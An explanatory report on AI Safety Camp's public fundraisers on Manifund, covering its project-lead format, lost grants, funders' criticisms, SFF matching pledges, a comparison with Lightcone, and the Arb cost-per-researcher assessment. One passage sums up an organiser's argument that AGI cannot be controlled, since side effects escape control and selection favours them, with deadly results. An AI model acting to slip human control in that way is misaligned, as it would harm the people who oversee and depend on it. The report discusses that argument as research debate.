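# AI Safety Camp's public fundraisers on Manifund

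## What is AI Safety Camp, and why did it ask the public for money?

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time online training programme for people who want to work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Participants work in small teams, each spending about three months on one research or advocacy project. The camp has run since 2018, mostly on grants from a few funders and a lot of underpaid work. The grants ran out in 2023, and that December the organisers asked for donations on Manifund, a charity whose website lets anyone donate to the projects it lists. They have asked for money there for every edition since.

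### How the camp works

Linda Linsefors, a physics PhD and former intern at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety research group, started the camp. Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of Effective Altruism Netherlands who posts online as "Remmelt", helped launch it and has organised every edition but the second. *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* lists Linsefors as an organiser of the 1st, 8th, 9th and 10th editions. Robert Kralisch, an independent researcher on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), joined for the 10th. Linsefors stepped down after that edition, citing tiredness with organising rather than a loss of faith in the camp.

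The early editions met in person. In the comments on the fundraising page *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen called the third and fourth editions the weakest. The third took place in a Spanish hotel while Ellen was burned out, and the organisers moved the fourth online in a hurry when Covid struck. Both ran on very little money. The camp has stayed online, though the organisers have talked of meeting in person again if they could afford it.

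The organisers made a bigger change with the 8th and 9th editions, when they built the programme around research leads. A research lead proposes a project, and the organisers help turn the idea into a written plan. They publish the accepted plans, and newcomers apply to the projects that interest them. The lead then reads the applications, interviews candidates, picks a team and runs the project. AI Safety Camp kept this sequence for the 2026 edition but used the title "project lead". *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, which an independent researcher wrote after interviewing participants and mentors, gives a rough estimate of about a hundred hours for this work.

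The organisers had practical reasons for the new format. Sorting applications had been the most time-consuming part of the job, and reviewers often could not tell whether someone suited a specialised project, whereas a project's lead usually can. Having leads also means the camp does not have to compete for the field's few well-known mentors. The obvious worry is that inexperienced leads will guide inexperienced participants. Linsefors called this "not a trivial question" and answered that every lead must write a proper plan and work on the project alongside the team.

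AI Safety Camp deliberately sets a low bar for accepting projects. Linsefors has described accepting anything with a reasonable plan, limited potential for harm and a theory of change (an account of how the work would reduce the risk) that holds up under some sensible set of assumptions. Projects do not compete for places. For the 9th edition, the organisers rejected a third of the proposals for projects to restrict AI development and a fifth of all the others, and admitted that as volunteers they had been less selective than they wanted. They trust participants to read a plan and decide for themselves. Linsefors reported that one participant in a recent edition regretted the time spent, while many alumni said the opposite.

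All this makes the camp cheap to run. The 9th edition took in 130 people on 26 projects, about half as many people as the previous eight editions combined. Linsefors put the cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant, compared with a guess of about $50,000 at MATS, a selective, full-time programme that pairs trainees with established researchers. The organisers' budgets for a 10th edition ranged from $58,000 to $313,000. The smallest covered two organisers for four months at $7,000 a month each, plus $2,000 for software. The largest added a third organiser, more months of work and $185,000 in stipends for leads and team members. Donors are therefore mostly paying for people's time. The organisers can cut the stipends and still hold a camp, but the camp cannot go on for long without organisers.

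### How the money stopped

Three funders matter to the story. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which the charity EA Funds closed in 2026, made mostly small grants to people and young projects working on catastrophic risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money that comes chiefly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its evaluators rank applications, and funders choose whose rankings to follow. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, was the largest grantmaker in AI safety. It also supplied about 45% of LTFF's funding in 2022, according to LTFF's managers in *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

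The trouble began with a fourth source, earlier grants that came from money made at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover money it gave away, so the organisers froze $255,000 in case they had to return it. On the cheapest budget, that would have paid for more than four editions of the camp.

In June 2023 they froze a year's worth of salary for three staff, and the operations coordinator had to leave. Linsefors and Ellen decided to run one more edition, the 9th, as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from SFF, which had earmarked it for stipends, so the camp could pay its participants but not its organisers. When the edition finished in spring 2024, the stipend money was also gone or nearly gone, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*.

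By then they had already asked the public for money. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) wrote that they had no savings left to do this again and would not run a 10th edition without funding. Donors gave enough for a pared-down 10th edition.

### Who declined what

The refusal that shaped the debate came from Oliver Habryka, one of LTFF's managers. He also heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place. In a comment that another reader copied into the discussion of the January 2024 appeal, Habryka said he had looked at the camp's research leads and their teams one by one and felt unexcited about almost all of them. He considered funding the few teams he liked, but they were only a small fraction of the total, and he recommended against a grant.

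Habryka thought the request he declined was for the 2023 edition. But Bergal and colleagues list a $72,500 LTFF grant from December 2022 for stipends at that camp. Habryka may have had the year wrong and turned down a later request, probably for the 9th edition. Or the fund may have paid for stipends and refused something else, such as salaries. The first explanation seems more likely because Habryka wrote of declining the programme as a whole, but neither the comment nor the grant list settles it.

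The same person had assessed the camp for SFF. The organisers told donors that the evaluator in their latest round at both funds had been too busy to look closely, and had guessed that he was not very interested in most of the projects or in the strand on restricting AI. Ellen later confirmed that the evaluator was Habryka. Linsefors has called his view "one opinion by one person", which is fair, but he evaluated the camp for two of the few funders it could apply to.

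Open Philanthropy played a smaller part than many readers assumed. Early in 2023 the organisers sent it a brief application to replace the frozen FTX money. It turned them down, as it did at least one other organisation that trains newcomers. The organisers had not applied to its regular programmes. Ellen explained in 2024 that these funded university courses, people early in their careers and schemes that select highly talented young people, and that the camp was none of these. Ellen had also publicly criticised Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies, and guessed that this had not helped.

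Linsefors was then preparing an application to a broader Open Philanthropy call for proposals. There is no sign that it led to a grant, and Ellen's list of the camp's income for the year before the 11th-edition appeal does not include Open Philanthropy. Linsefors wrote in January 2025 of still being unwilling to apply for grants after bad experiences with applications, so this one may never have been submitted.

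SFF did appear on that list, with $30,000 in speculation grants, quick awards that individual grantors can make before the fund's main round. The camp received nothing from the main round. One piece of feedback was warm. According to the other, SFF had about a hundred projects to consider and less money to give since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding the rationalist community around LessWrong.

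A shortage of money also explains part of the LTFF's refusal. At the end of 2022, the fund raised its bar to a level that would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. By mid-2023 it was also holding back roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the bar. A project its managers found middling would have struggled to get funding in 2023 even if it was no worse than before.

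### Had the camp become worse?

Habryka thought it was worse. He stood by LTFF's grants to the early camps but expected much less of the camps after 2021, because he thought their research leads were much weaker. This mattered more under the new format, since a strong programme can't make up for a weak lead if the lead shapes the whole project. For the same reason, he did not want to rely on what past camps had achieved. He thought the consultancy Arb Research had done so in an assessment that the organisers commissioned.

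Habryka based this forecast on the camp's people and plans, not on measured results. His taste in research topics doesn't fully explain it, since he also supported work whose direction he strongly disagreed with. In the same LTFF report, he explained a $220,000 grant to one such alignment researcher, Alexander Turner, and ranked his grants to Turner among the fund's best of recent years. Turner had already produced work that impressed Habryka. The camp is meant to find people before they have such a record, and most of its leads had none.

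Linsefors replied that people in AI safety are commonly unexcited by most of what others in the field do. If a camp accepts many kinds of project, any one reader will like a few and think poorly of most, and two readers will disagree about which ones are good. Linsefors also pointed out that Habryka's change of mind coincided with the general fall in funding. These are reasonable points about why someone might dislike most of the list, but they don't quite address the claim that the leads had become weaker by the same reader's standards.

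Lucius Bushnaq, then an interpretability researcher (someone who studies the inner workings of AI models) at Apollo Research, addressed that claim more directly. Bushnaq had attended the 2022 edition, which had established mentors. After a brief look, Bushnaq thought the 9th edition's projects were no worse on average, which came as a surprise. Bushnaq was not neutral, and had credited the camp with a career and given it €5,000. But LTFF had itself put $125,000 into the project that Bushnaq's team continued after the camp. Bushnaq also doubted that a funder's refusal was strong evidence, given the quality of the funders, and one person in the thread who had sided against the camp agreed that funding decisions were weak evidence.

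Others in the January 2024 discussion asked whether the field still needed the camp. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thought there was an over 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining, and said that MATS had become more prestigious and would draw the best applicants. Linsefors granted that the camp's participants were less talented on average. But concluding that only programmes like MATS are worth running requires believing both that only top talent matters and that selective programmes never reject anyone worth having. Linsefors was unsure about the first claim and found the second absurd, since some people attend the camp and later get into MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, another alumnus, thought MATS had more impact but cost perhaps fifty times as much.

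In January 2025, during the next fundraiser, Habryka instead gave Ellen's judgement as his main reason. He wrote that he would have considered filling the funding gap himself if he hadn't thought Ellen's reasoning had declined. His best guess was that it would be marginally good for the camp to end and for someone else to take up the task.

The disagreement is about Ellen's view that no one can control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks. Ellen argues, roughly, that a more capable system needs more components to process information, and that the ways those components can interact with each other and their surroundings grow faster than any control system's ability to detect, model and correct the effects. Selection then acts on the effects that escape control, so components whose side effects help them persist become more common.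 Ellen expects the result to be deadly to humans. Bushnaq, who had debated this with Ellen at length, came away thinking Ellen was wrong, because he believed a sufficiently powerful system could keep such effects in check. Habryka found the arguments unintelligible and Ellen far too confident in them, and said that people had already spent many hours explaining why.

Ellen objected that critics were passing judgement without saying where the reasoning failed. Anders Sandberg, a long-time researcher on such risks, was working with two mathematicians on a formal version, and Ellen suggested that Habryka look again when it was ready. Ellen had earlier apologised for some of the posts that did the damage, saying they were too unpolished to share. Other grantmakers evidently saw merit in the idea, since SFF has given $305,000 to this line of research, about ten times what its grantors gave the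 camp itself in 2024.

Linsefors thought it didn't matter to the camp if one organiser was wrong about this, because each organiser can accept projects alone, Ellen had accepted none that Linsefors would have rejected, and the research leads run the projects once they are accepted. Linsefors added that Ellen was the one person who had kept the camp going from year to year. Habryka answered that organisers shape a programme's culture, that people close to the camp had told him it was getting worse, and that he knew of three or four conversations in which people had hesitated to apply because of Ellen. This gave Bushnaq "serious pause", but not enough to withhold a second donation, because Ellen had held the same views in 2022 and Bushnaq thought that year's camp had been excellent.

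Habryka's evidence here is second-hand and comes from his own circle. Applications for the 10th edition rose by 65%, to 405, so Ellen's reputation was not deterring large numbers of people. It may still have deterred some of the strongest candidates, which the total number of applications would not show.

Lightcone was also short of money that winter, and Manifund hosts a separate fundraiser under Habryka's name. Lightcone and AI Safety Camp were appealing to many of the same donors. That is a reason to examine Habryka's arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

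### The stop/pause projects

Ellen's part of the camp consists of stop/pause projects, which aim to slow, restrict or halt AI development. The 9th edition had four. Peter Barnett, who attended the camp in 2021, worried that three of them were about communication, politics or advocacy, and that clumsy advocacy would make people in AI safety look uninformed or careless. Barnett also worried that newcomers might not realise how unusual the organisers' views were. Barnett would have preferred projects that studied a question first, such as how lawyers and programmers could stop AI companies from using people's data, but still thought the camp was likely to be good on net.

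Ellen replied that each project had a narrow scope. One was engineering work on specifying the setting that a model is built for. Another was journalism about present misuses of generative AI, and a third helped artists and writers bring legal claims under existing law. The last would assess possible campaigns aimed at the US Congress without carrying them out. Ellen had considered this last project borderline and let it go ahead on the condition that its lead recruit people with policy communication experience.

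Linsefors thinks alignment is probably possible, but supports these projects because the field does not have enough time to solve it at the current pace. Habryka objected to Ellen in 2025, but called the case for stopping AI reasonable. Some donors did object to the cause. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, gave $1,000 to the 11th edition but hesitated to give more, partly because the stop/pause framing seemed polarising and partly because Chen leaned, if anything, towards wanting AGI sooner. Ellen answered that the camp hosted about five times as many projects of other kinds. Ellen also volunteered that growth in the stop/pause projects was the most exciting prospect for the year ahead, and that alumni who had gone to work at OpenAI and DeepMind were a reason not to donate.

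SFF returned to support the 12th edition with a promise to match donations. For that edition, AI Safety Camp has accepted one of its critics' points and plans to examine the assumptions behind proposals more rigorously before accepting them. It also wants to incubate more projects in neglected areas, "particularly for slowing down AI development".

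## How did the fundraisers work, and how much did they raise?

An organiser who wants money through Manifund posts a public case for the project, with a funding goal, a minimum and a closing date, and donors pledge money. The terms on AI Safety Camp's request for the 12th edition are typical: the organiser signs a grant agreement, pledges have to reach the minimum, and Manifund has to approve the grant. If pledges fall short or Manifund rejects the grant, donors get their money back. If the project is funded, people can keep giving after the closing date, so totals keep rising.

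The minimum protects donors from paying for a camp that has too little money to start. Jason, who offered $500 to the 11th edition, found it odd that others weren't keener on the camp, but pledged anyway because the money would only go to the camp if other people together offered about thirty times as much. The minimum doesn't protect donors from paying for a camp that would have gone ahead without their money.

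Donors can also comment publicly, and Manifund shows how much they gave next to their names. Austin Chen, who donated to the 11th edition, wrote that the gift was meant to signal support, and asked in the same comment why other donors weren't excited about the camp.

The first drive came close to failing. In January 2024, five donors had pledged a total of $7,000 towards a minimum of $28,000. If pledges had not reached the minimum, Manifund would have returned the money and the camp would have received nothing through the site.

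### The 10th and 11th editions

Even $28,000 would not have paid for a normal camp, since it was about half of AI Safety Camp's lowest budget. For that sum, the organisers offered to help the research leads get started over two and a half months and then let them continue on their own. Pledges came in slowly, and the organisers had to ask Manifund for a two-week extension to keep the fundraiser from lapsing.

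The fundraiser passed its minimum. Donors had given $48,257 by the time the camp first withdrew money, and a year later the organisers put the total at about $65,500. A few late gifts have since brought it to $68,463, based on the payments on Ellen's Manifund profile.

The 10th edition cost $189,000, including $110,000 for three organisers' salaries and $76,000 for stipends. Donations through Manifund would cover a little over a third of that, but they mattered more than this share suggests because they arrived before the rest of the money. In spring 2024, Ellen thanked donors for giving the organisers the "mental and financial space" to begin preparing. Ellen added that the camp had just found enough money for back pay and the 10th edition's salaries, but did not say where it came from. The organisers might have kept going until then without the donations, but they could not have known that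 more money was coming.

For the 11th edition, Ellen set out what four different sums would buy:

- $15,000, the minimum, would not pay for a full camp. Ellen and Robert Kralisch would support ten projects between them.
- $40,000 would pay for a camp with 25 projects.
- $70,000 would add a third organiser and allow 35 projects.
- $300,000, the goal, would add stipends and allow 40 projects.

The lower sums look small partly because the organisers expected to have about $21,000 left over from earlier camps. With that added, each of the two organisers would get $18,000 if the fundraiser raised $15,000, and $30,500 if it raised $40,000. Stipends made up about three quarters of the $300,000 goal. When a reader suggested that stipends took most of the money and produced perhaps a fifth of the benefit, one of the organisers more or less agreed, and said this was why stipends came last among the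 camp's priorities.

The drive had raised only $6,000 as its deadline of 1 February 2025 approached. Pledges then rose to $7,980, still well short of the minimum. A gift of $12,020 brought the total to exactly $20,000, and another of $20,000 brought it to $40,000, the price of a full edition. The donor or donors were probably aiming for that figure, which suggests that listing a price for each outcome helped persuade at least one large donor. Smaller gifts and a later gift of $5,000 brought the total to $45,185.

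### The Survival and Flourishing Fund returns

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) left the camp out of its main round in 2024. In 2025 it recommended $200,000 for the camp, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Of this, $90,000 was unconditional, including $20,000 that SFF had already advanced as a speculation grant. The other $110,000 was a matching pledge, which the camp could claim only by raising money elsewhere before the end of March 2026.

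SFF had three panels of evaluators that year, and the whole $200,000 came from one of them, the Freedom Track. Its members were Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI whose praise the organisers quote at the top of their appeals; Nell Watson, who had run projects in several editions of the camp and given $200 to the 11th; and a third person who chose to stay anonymous.

SFF published the panel's total but not how each member rated the camp. Oliver Habryka says SFF is strict about recusing evaluators with close ties to applicants, so Watson may have had no say. SFF designed its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if the others are not, so the award shows that at least one of the three panel members thought highly of the camp. The organisers overstated this when they told donors that the match demonstrated SFF's confidence in the camp.

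The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains how the pledges work. Applicants choose a deadline and a rate between $0.25 and $4 of SFF money for each outside dollar. Choosing a match improves their chances, because SFF's algorithm estimates how much outside money the pledge will attract and scales up the evaluators' ratings accordingly. A lower rate requires more outside money, so it earns a bigger boost. AI Safety Camp chose the default rate of $1 for each outside dollar.

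SFF pays the match at the end of each quarter, after checking the donations, if it owes at least $10,000. It doesn't match money from Jaan Tallinn or organizations he funds. It does match gifts that people had already planned, as long as the money arrives after SFF announces the pledge. AI Safety Camp told donors that SFF would otherwise hold the money for a while and then spend it on something else. If so, each matched dollar brings the camp a second dollar that would eventually have gone to other projects.

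The organisers first used the match on Every.org, another donation site, before the 11th edition began. Three donors gave $20,000 there, and two of them earmarked a combined $15,000 for stop/pause projects, the cause that had made Chen hesitate. Ellen was then preparing ten such projects, twice as many as the year before, alongside 19 that Kralisch had accepted in other areas.

These gifts reduced the unclaimed match from $110,000 to $90,000. A single gift of $40,000 on Manifund in early 2026 then reduced it to $50,000. At this matching rate, the drop in the unclaimed match equals the donations that the organisers counted towards it, and the two sites' totals agree with that figure. The figure may leave out some donations, because Manifund donors had to email the organisers a receipt and agree to let SFF contact them for their gifts to count. It also does not show whether the match persuaded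 anyone to give.

### The 12th edition

The 12th-edition fundraiser had a minimum of $20,000, a goal of $90,000 and a closing date of 6 March 2026. The goal equalled the unclaimed matching funds, so meeting it would have brought in $180,000, the top of the organisers' budget. The first $126,000 was for basic costs, mainly salaries, plus up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing power. The rest would let the organisers plan beyond a single edition and look for a third organiser.

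Donors gave $40,290, and all but $290 came from the one large gift. The match brought the total to about $80,000, less than two thirds of the basic costs. About $50,000 of SFF's pledge seems to have expired unclaimed.

The appeal also drew much less discussion than the previous one. One of the few commenters, Erik Leklem, was taking part in an 11th-edition project on mass movements for safe AI. Leklem credited the camp with encouraging a move from a US government career into AI safety.

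On the camp's usual calendar, the 12th edition would begin in early 2027. Ellen has not announced a start date or a cancellation in updates to donors on Manifund, and has not opened a newer fundraiser there. Another grant could still change the camp's position. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce the results of its 2026 round in the autumn and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all applicants.

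### Did the warnings put donors off?

The organisers warned in late 2023 and again in January 2024 that the camp might be over. A year later they wrote that without funding there was "a good chance" they would move on to other work. They put it this way because once organisers take other jobs, somebody has to rebuild the programme from scratch, which Ellen argued costs more than keeping it going through a bad period.

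The organisers also posted their appeals on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter thought they could not keep appealing for rescue indefinitely. People who donate to rescue a camp want to hear how it will become easier to finance. The commenter also suspected that the $300,000 goal discouraged small donors, who would overlook the $15,000 minimum and assume that their money made no difference. One of the organisers called such suggestions speculative and answered that the camp had survived every year by running the programme they thought best. That may be a fair defence of the programme, but the camp's repeated survival also gives donors a reason to discount the next warning.

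The results provide little evidence for the commenter's view. The 10th-edition fundraiser had the starkest warning and budgets of up to $313,000, and it raised the most. For the 12th, the organisers dropped the warning, cut the goal to $90,000 and offered to double every gift, yet they raised almost nothing beyond one donor's $40,000. This comparison is a poor test because other things had changed too. SFF had just awarded the camp money, so the need may have looked less urgent. Some earlier donors may also have grown tired of the requests, which would fit the complaint about repetition.

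### Lightcone's two drives

Lightcone Infrastructure asked for far more in late 2024. It had about $200,000 in the bank and wanted $3 million for the next twelve months. Habryka said that with less than $2 million it would probably have to close or make very deep cuts. The fundraiser had raised over $2.1 million when it ended in January 2025, and Habryka expected another $100,000 to $200,000 to come in.

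Lightcone needed much of the money for Lighthaven, the Berkeley venue it had bought for $16.5 million and renovated for about $6 million. The mortgage costs $1 million a year in interest, and Lightcone had to make two of these payments in 2025 because it had deferred one. After subtracting the venue's income, Lightcone spent $3.1 million that year, almost exactly what donors had given.

Lightcone Infrastructure needed about $2 million for 2026 to carry on as before and hoped for $3 million. Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. The Every.org counter for *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155. Lightcone also invited donors to arrange gifts directly, so the full total is probably higher, but it is unclear by how much.

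SFF also supported this drive, with a $500,000 pledge at 25 cents per dollar. Lightcone told its donors to expect 12.5 cents, probably because it owed Tallinn for helping to pay its settlement with the bankrupt FTX estate. Tallinn planned to withhold half of any future SFF awards to Lightcone until the total withheld reached $1.29 million.

| Drive | Least needed | Goal | SFF match per $1 | Raised, before matching |
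|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC, 10th edition (2023–24) | $28,000 | Budgets of $58,000 to $313,000 | None | $68,463 |
| AISC, 11th edition (2024–25) | $15,000 for ten projects, $40,000 for a camp | $300,000 | None | $45,185 |
| AISC, 12th edition (2026) | $20,000 | $90,000 | $1 | $40,290 |
| Lightcone (2024–25) | $2 million | $3 million | None | Over $2.1 million |
| Lightcone (for 2026) | $1.4 million | $2 million to carry on, $3 million hoped for | $0.125 | At least $1,457,155 |

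In the winter when both were raising money, Lightcone reached about 70% of its goal and AI Safety Camp reached 15%. These percentages overstate how much better Lightcone did, because its goal was roughly a year's costs, while most of the camp's goal was for stipends it could do without. Lightcone raised at least 5% more than it needed to avoid closure or deep cuts, and the camp raised 13% more than the cost of a full edition.

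The two also gave different reasons for turning to the public. Habryka argued that the institutions that used to fund Lightcone still thought well of it but could no longer fund it. The FTX Future Fund had collapsed, and Lightcone had returned about half of the money it received from the fund. Good Ventures, which funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, would not accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. Habryka attributed this to concern for the reputation of Good Ventures' co-founder, Dustin Moskovitz. At SFF, about half the evaluators usually had to recuse themselves. Lightcone had never applied to the LTFF because Habryka helped run it.

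Most of this is Lightcone's own account of what other people think of it, but figures from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) support part of it. In 2025 SFF recommended $1.311 million for Lightcone, including $1.245 million from the Main Track, the panel that gave the camp nothing. Lightcone has ties to SFF, having helped build the software that runs its grant rounds, but the evaluators on that panel evidently rated Lightcone highly.

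AI Safety Camp could not say the same of its former funders, since Habryka had advised the LTFF against funding it based on the merits of its projects. Some people suspected that Open Philanthropy had declined for political reasons because Ellen had taken part in protests against AI companies, but the head of its field-building team replied that the protests had played no part in the decision. Donors who trusted the big funders' judgement could take Lightcone's lack of grants as a reason to give, but to support the camp they had to believe that an evaluator who had looked at it was wrong.

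## Are the impact claims sound, and do they persuade small donors?

In January 2025, when the fundraiser for its 11th edition was still short of its minimum, AI Safety Camp posted a short appeal based on three figures: at least $1.4 million in grants to projects started at the camp, at least 43 jobs taken by alumni, and at least ten organisations started by alumni. These figures are fairly sound as counts but much weaker as evidence of counterfactual impact, meaning results that would not have happened without the camp.

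### Jobs, organisations and grants

Ellen lists the alumni's positions by employer. The list adds up to 29 jobs, so the 43 must also include some of the founders, interns or visiting scholars on it. It includes at least 16 founders across ten organisations. Ellen names Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab as examples of organisations that came out of conversations at the camp. For some of the others, the list shows only that a founder once attended. It also includes a job at OpenAI, although the organisers consider positions there net negative.

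The grants total $1.378 million and went to 11 of the roughly 100 projects in the first nine editions. An 8th-edition project on policy for high-risk AI received $594,000 of this. A 7th-edition project called "AGI Inherent Non-Safety" received $305,000 from SFF. Ellen reports the same sum for the work with Anders Sandberg on AI uncontrollability, so this is almost certainly the same project. If so, 22% of the total went to an organiser's own project. The 7th- and 8th-edition projects together received 65%.

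A year earlier, AI Safety Camp had put the total at $613,000. Most of the increase since then went to the same two projects ($584,000 to the policy work and $135,000 to Ellen's), so it is weak evidence of how a typical camp project fares. The list probably also omits some grants. Bushnaq pointed out that an early version omitted LTFF's grant to Bushnaq's team.

About 79% of the money came from SFF, LTFF and Open Philanthropy, each of which had at some point turned down a request from the camp itself. This helps the camp's case a little, because sceptical funders still found some of its projects worth paying for. But those funders could have funded other work instead, and the grants don't show that the projects needed the camp to get started.

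The evidence that a project needed the camp is strongest for the policy project. It probably became AI Standards Lab, which Ariel Gil says began as a project in the camp's 8th edition. Gil guesses that without the camp, a full-time job in the field would have come at least a year later and the European Union's AI standards would be "a lot weaker". This is a direct claim about what the camp changed, though Gil is judging their own work. If the policy project did become AI Standards Lab, it also counts towards all three headline numbers.

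One reader of the January appeal asked what participants would have been doing otherwise. Linsefors replied to the rest of the comment but did not answer that question.

### The Arb assessment

Arb Research's January 2024 assessment, by Holton and Yagudin, is the most serious attempt to measure the camp's impact. It focused on the number of people who became AI safety researchers and would not have done so without the camp.

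Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants from every edition and got 24 replies, about 10% of the total. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Holton and Yagudin also searched through the careers of 101 people from the 4th, 5th and 6th editions. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or anything that grew out of it. Removing those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

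From this they estimated that 5–10% of participants become new researchers, and put 70% confidence on that range. The cost of each one is then:

cost per new researcher = yearly cost of the camp ÷ (conversion rate × number of participants)

They assumed 100 participants and a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000. If the camp spends $60,000 and 10% of participants become researchers, each new researcher costs $6,000. If it spends $300,000 and 5% become researchers, each costs $60,000.

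The organisers' January 2024 appeal quoted a narrower range, $12,000 to $30,000, which also appears in the assessment's summary. Holton and Yagudin got it by pairing the small budget with the low conversion rate and the large budget with the high one. That is reasonable if a better-funded camp converts more people, but their data don't test this.

They also calculated a lower bound of 1.6% (4 of 249 people) by assuming that the camp converted nobody who didn't answer the survey. The table applies all three rates to their two budgets and to the cost of the 10th edition, which Ellen put at $189,000.

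| Conversion rate | $60,000 budget | $189,000 (10th edition) | $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $19,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $38,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,000 | $118,000 | $187,000 |

The bottom row is almost certainly too pessimistic, since the career search found eight plausible cases among just 101 of those people. Holton and Yagudin estimate that LTFF pays $53,000 a year for someone to train in AI safety, and conclude that the camp produces researchers at a similar or lower cost. At the bottom row's rate of 1.6%, that is true only on the smallest budget. None of these figures include the unpaid time of organisers, research leads and participants, which would be expensive to pay for.

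### How much weight can it bear?

Arb's financial and personal ties to the camp may have biased its assessment. The organisers paid Arb $10,000 for the work. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are both alumni with friends in the camp's community, and they and the organisers were able to comment on a draft. The camp also counts Arb among its successes. Leech appears in the results as one of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal and as the example of a typical researcher it produces.

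Ellen replied that Leech had deliberately stood back and given the work to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, but agreed that people should read the report with some skepticism. Linsefors said the organisers had wanted to test their own beliefs and would not want Arb to hide a bad result. One commenter thought a consultancy would hesitate to upset a client even if it expected no more work from them.

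Holton and Yagudin disclosed the ties and published their counts, so readers can redo the arithmetic. But the step from 21 people to eight depended on the evaluators' reading of individual careers, which readers can't check. Even if the evaluators judged every case correctly, with a sample of only 101, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. People who apply to an AI safety programme are already interested in AI safety, and some would have published anyway. AI Safety Camp received 222 team applications for 2024 and accepted about 130 people, so it could have compared them with the applicants it rejected. The accepted applicants were probably stronger, so this comparison would have overstated the camp's effect, but a small difference between the groups would have suggested that the camp had little effect.

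The assessment could also be too harsh. It doesn't count cases where the camp brought forward a career that would have happened anyway, which several alumni describe. JJ Hepburn, who attended the 3rd edition, thinks the camp brought forward full-time work in the field by at least 18 months. The assessment also leaves out publications that continue a camp project, so it could miss someone like Bushnaq, who worked on a camp project for two more years.

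Holton and Yagudin did not assess the quality of anyone's research, and they say doing so could change their conclusion. Thomas Kwa thought this made the count of researchers a poor measure, because a few people produce most of the value in research. Kwa also noted that only two of the papers listed in the camp's funding case dated from 2022 or later, and neither was at a top conference. Bushnaq answered that the list had only eight papers, too few to show a decline. Linsefors added that many alumni had published a good deal since the camp, and agreed that it would count heavily against the camp if none had been very successful.

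A discussion under the assessment showed how much depends on such assumptions. A reader pointed to a model from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that compares programmes by how many quality-adjusted years of research they produce. Arb assumed that each new researcher costs $30,000 and contributes ten such years, which gives 333 years per $1 million. But the model discounts future work by 20% a year and counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Rough adjustments for both reduced Arb's figure to about 75, and Arb noted that a three-year delay before people enter the field would halve that.

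The results may not apply to the current camp either. The career search covered three editions, all from before the organisers built the programme around research leads, and Habryka thought the later camps were worse. Holton and Yagudin wanted to repeat the exercise on the larger 8th edition.

They had no comparable figures for MATS. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mostly speeds up people who might have entered the field anyway, so counting only the people it brought into the field would miss much of what it does. Kidd also pointed out that some researchers attend both programmes, and suggested judging each by how well it does its part in turning interested people into employable researchers. One commenter had left a job, started with AI Safety Camp, gone on to MATS and then become an independent researcher. If both programmes claimed that career, it would be counted twice. Linsefors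 agreed that the two programmes do different things but rejected the idea of a pipeline with fixed stages, because people come to the camp at very different points and sometimes return to help on someone else's project.

Linsefors had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered to them, and to ask people who had attended several programmes how they would divide the credit among them. Arb was to publish the answers in a second report, which does not seem to have appeared. That report would have relied on alumni's own guesses, but covered the people who matter most if a few careers account for most of the impact.

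Some broader evidence favours the camp. It came top for average usefulness in a survey by Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher. A member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the team's surveys point to large effects of past programmes on people now working on AI safety. That supports training programmes in general, but it comes from a team whose job is to fund them.

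The camp has probably brought some people into AI safety who would otherwise have stayed out, and brought others in sooner. A cost of $20,000 to $40,000 per new researcher is plausible for a camp like the 10th edition, but the true figure could be several times higher. Nobody has measured whether those researchers do valuable work.

### What moved the donors

Donors who explained why they gave rarely cited these figures. None of the donors who commented on the fundraising pages for the 10th and 11th editions mentioned a cost per researcher, and the written case for the 11th didn't include one.

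Twelve people who gave to the 11th edition on Manifund also commented there, and eight of them had taken part in the camp or led a project. Bushnaq gave the most, $5,500 in all, and wrote that without the camp, finding a job in AI safety would probably have taken at least a year longer, and might never have happened. Others gave $50 or $100 and described the camp as their way into the field. Tristan Williams, who had led a project, had doubts about stipends but thought it obvious that donors should pay the organisers. Williams had "no idea" what the counterfactual impact was, though two members of the team had since turned to AI safety.

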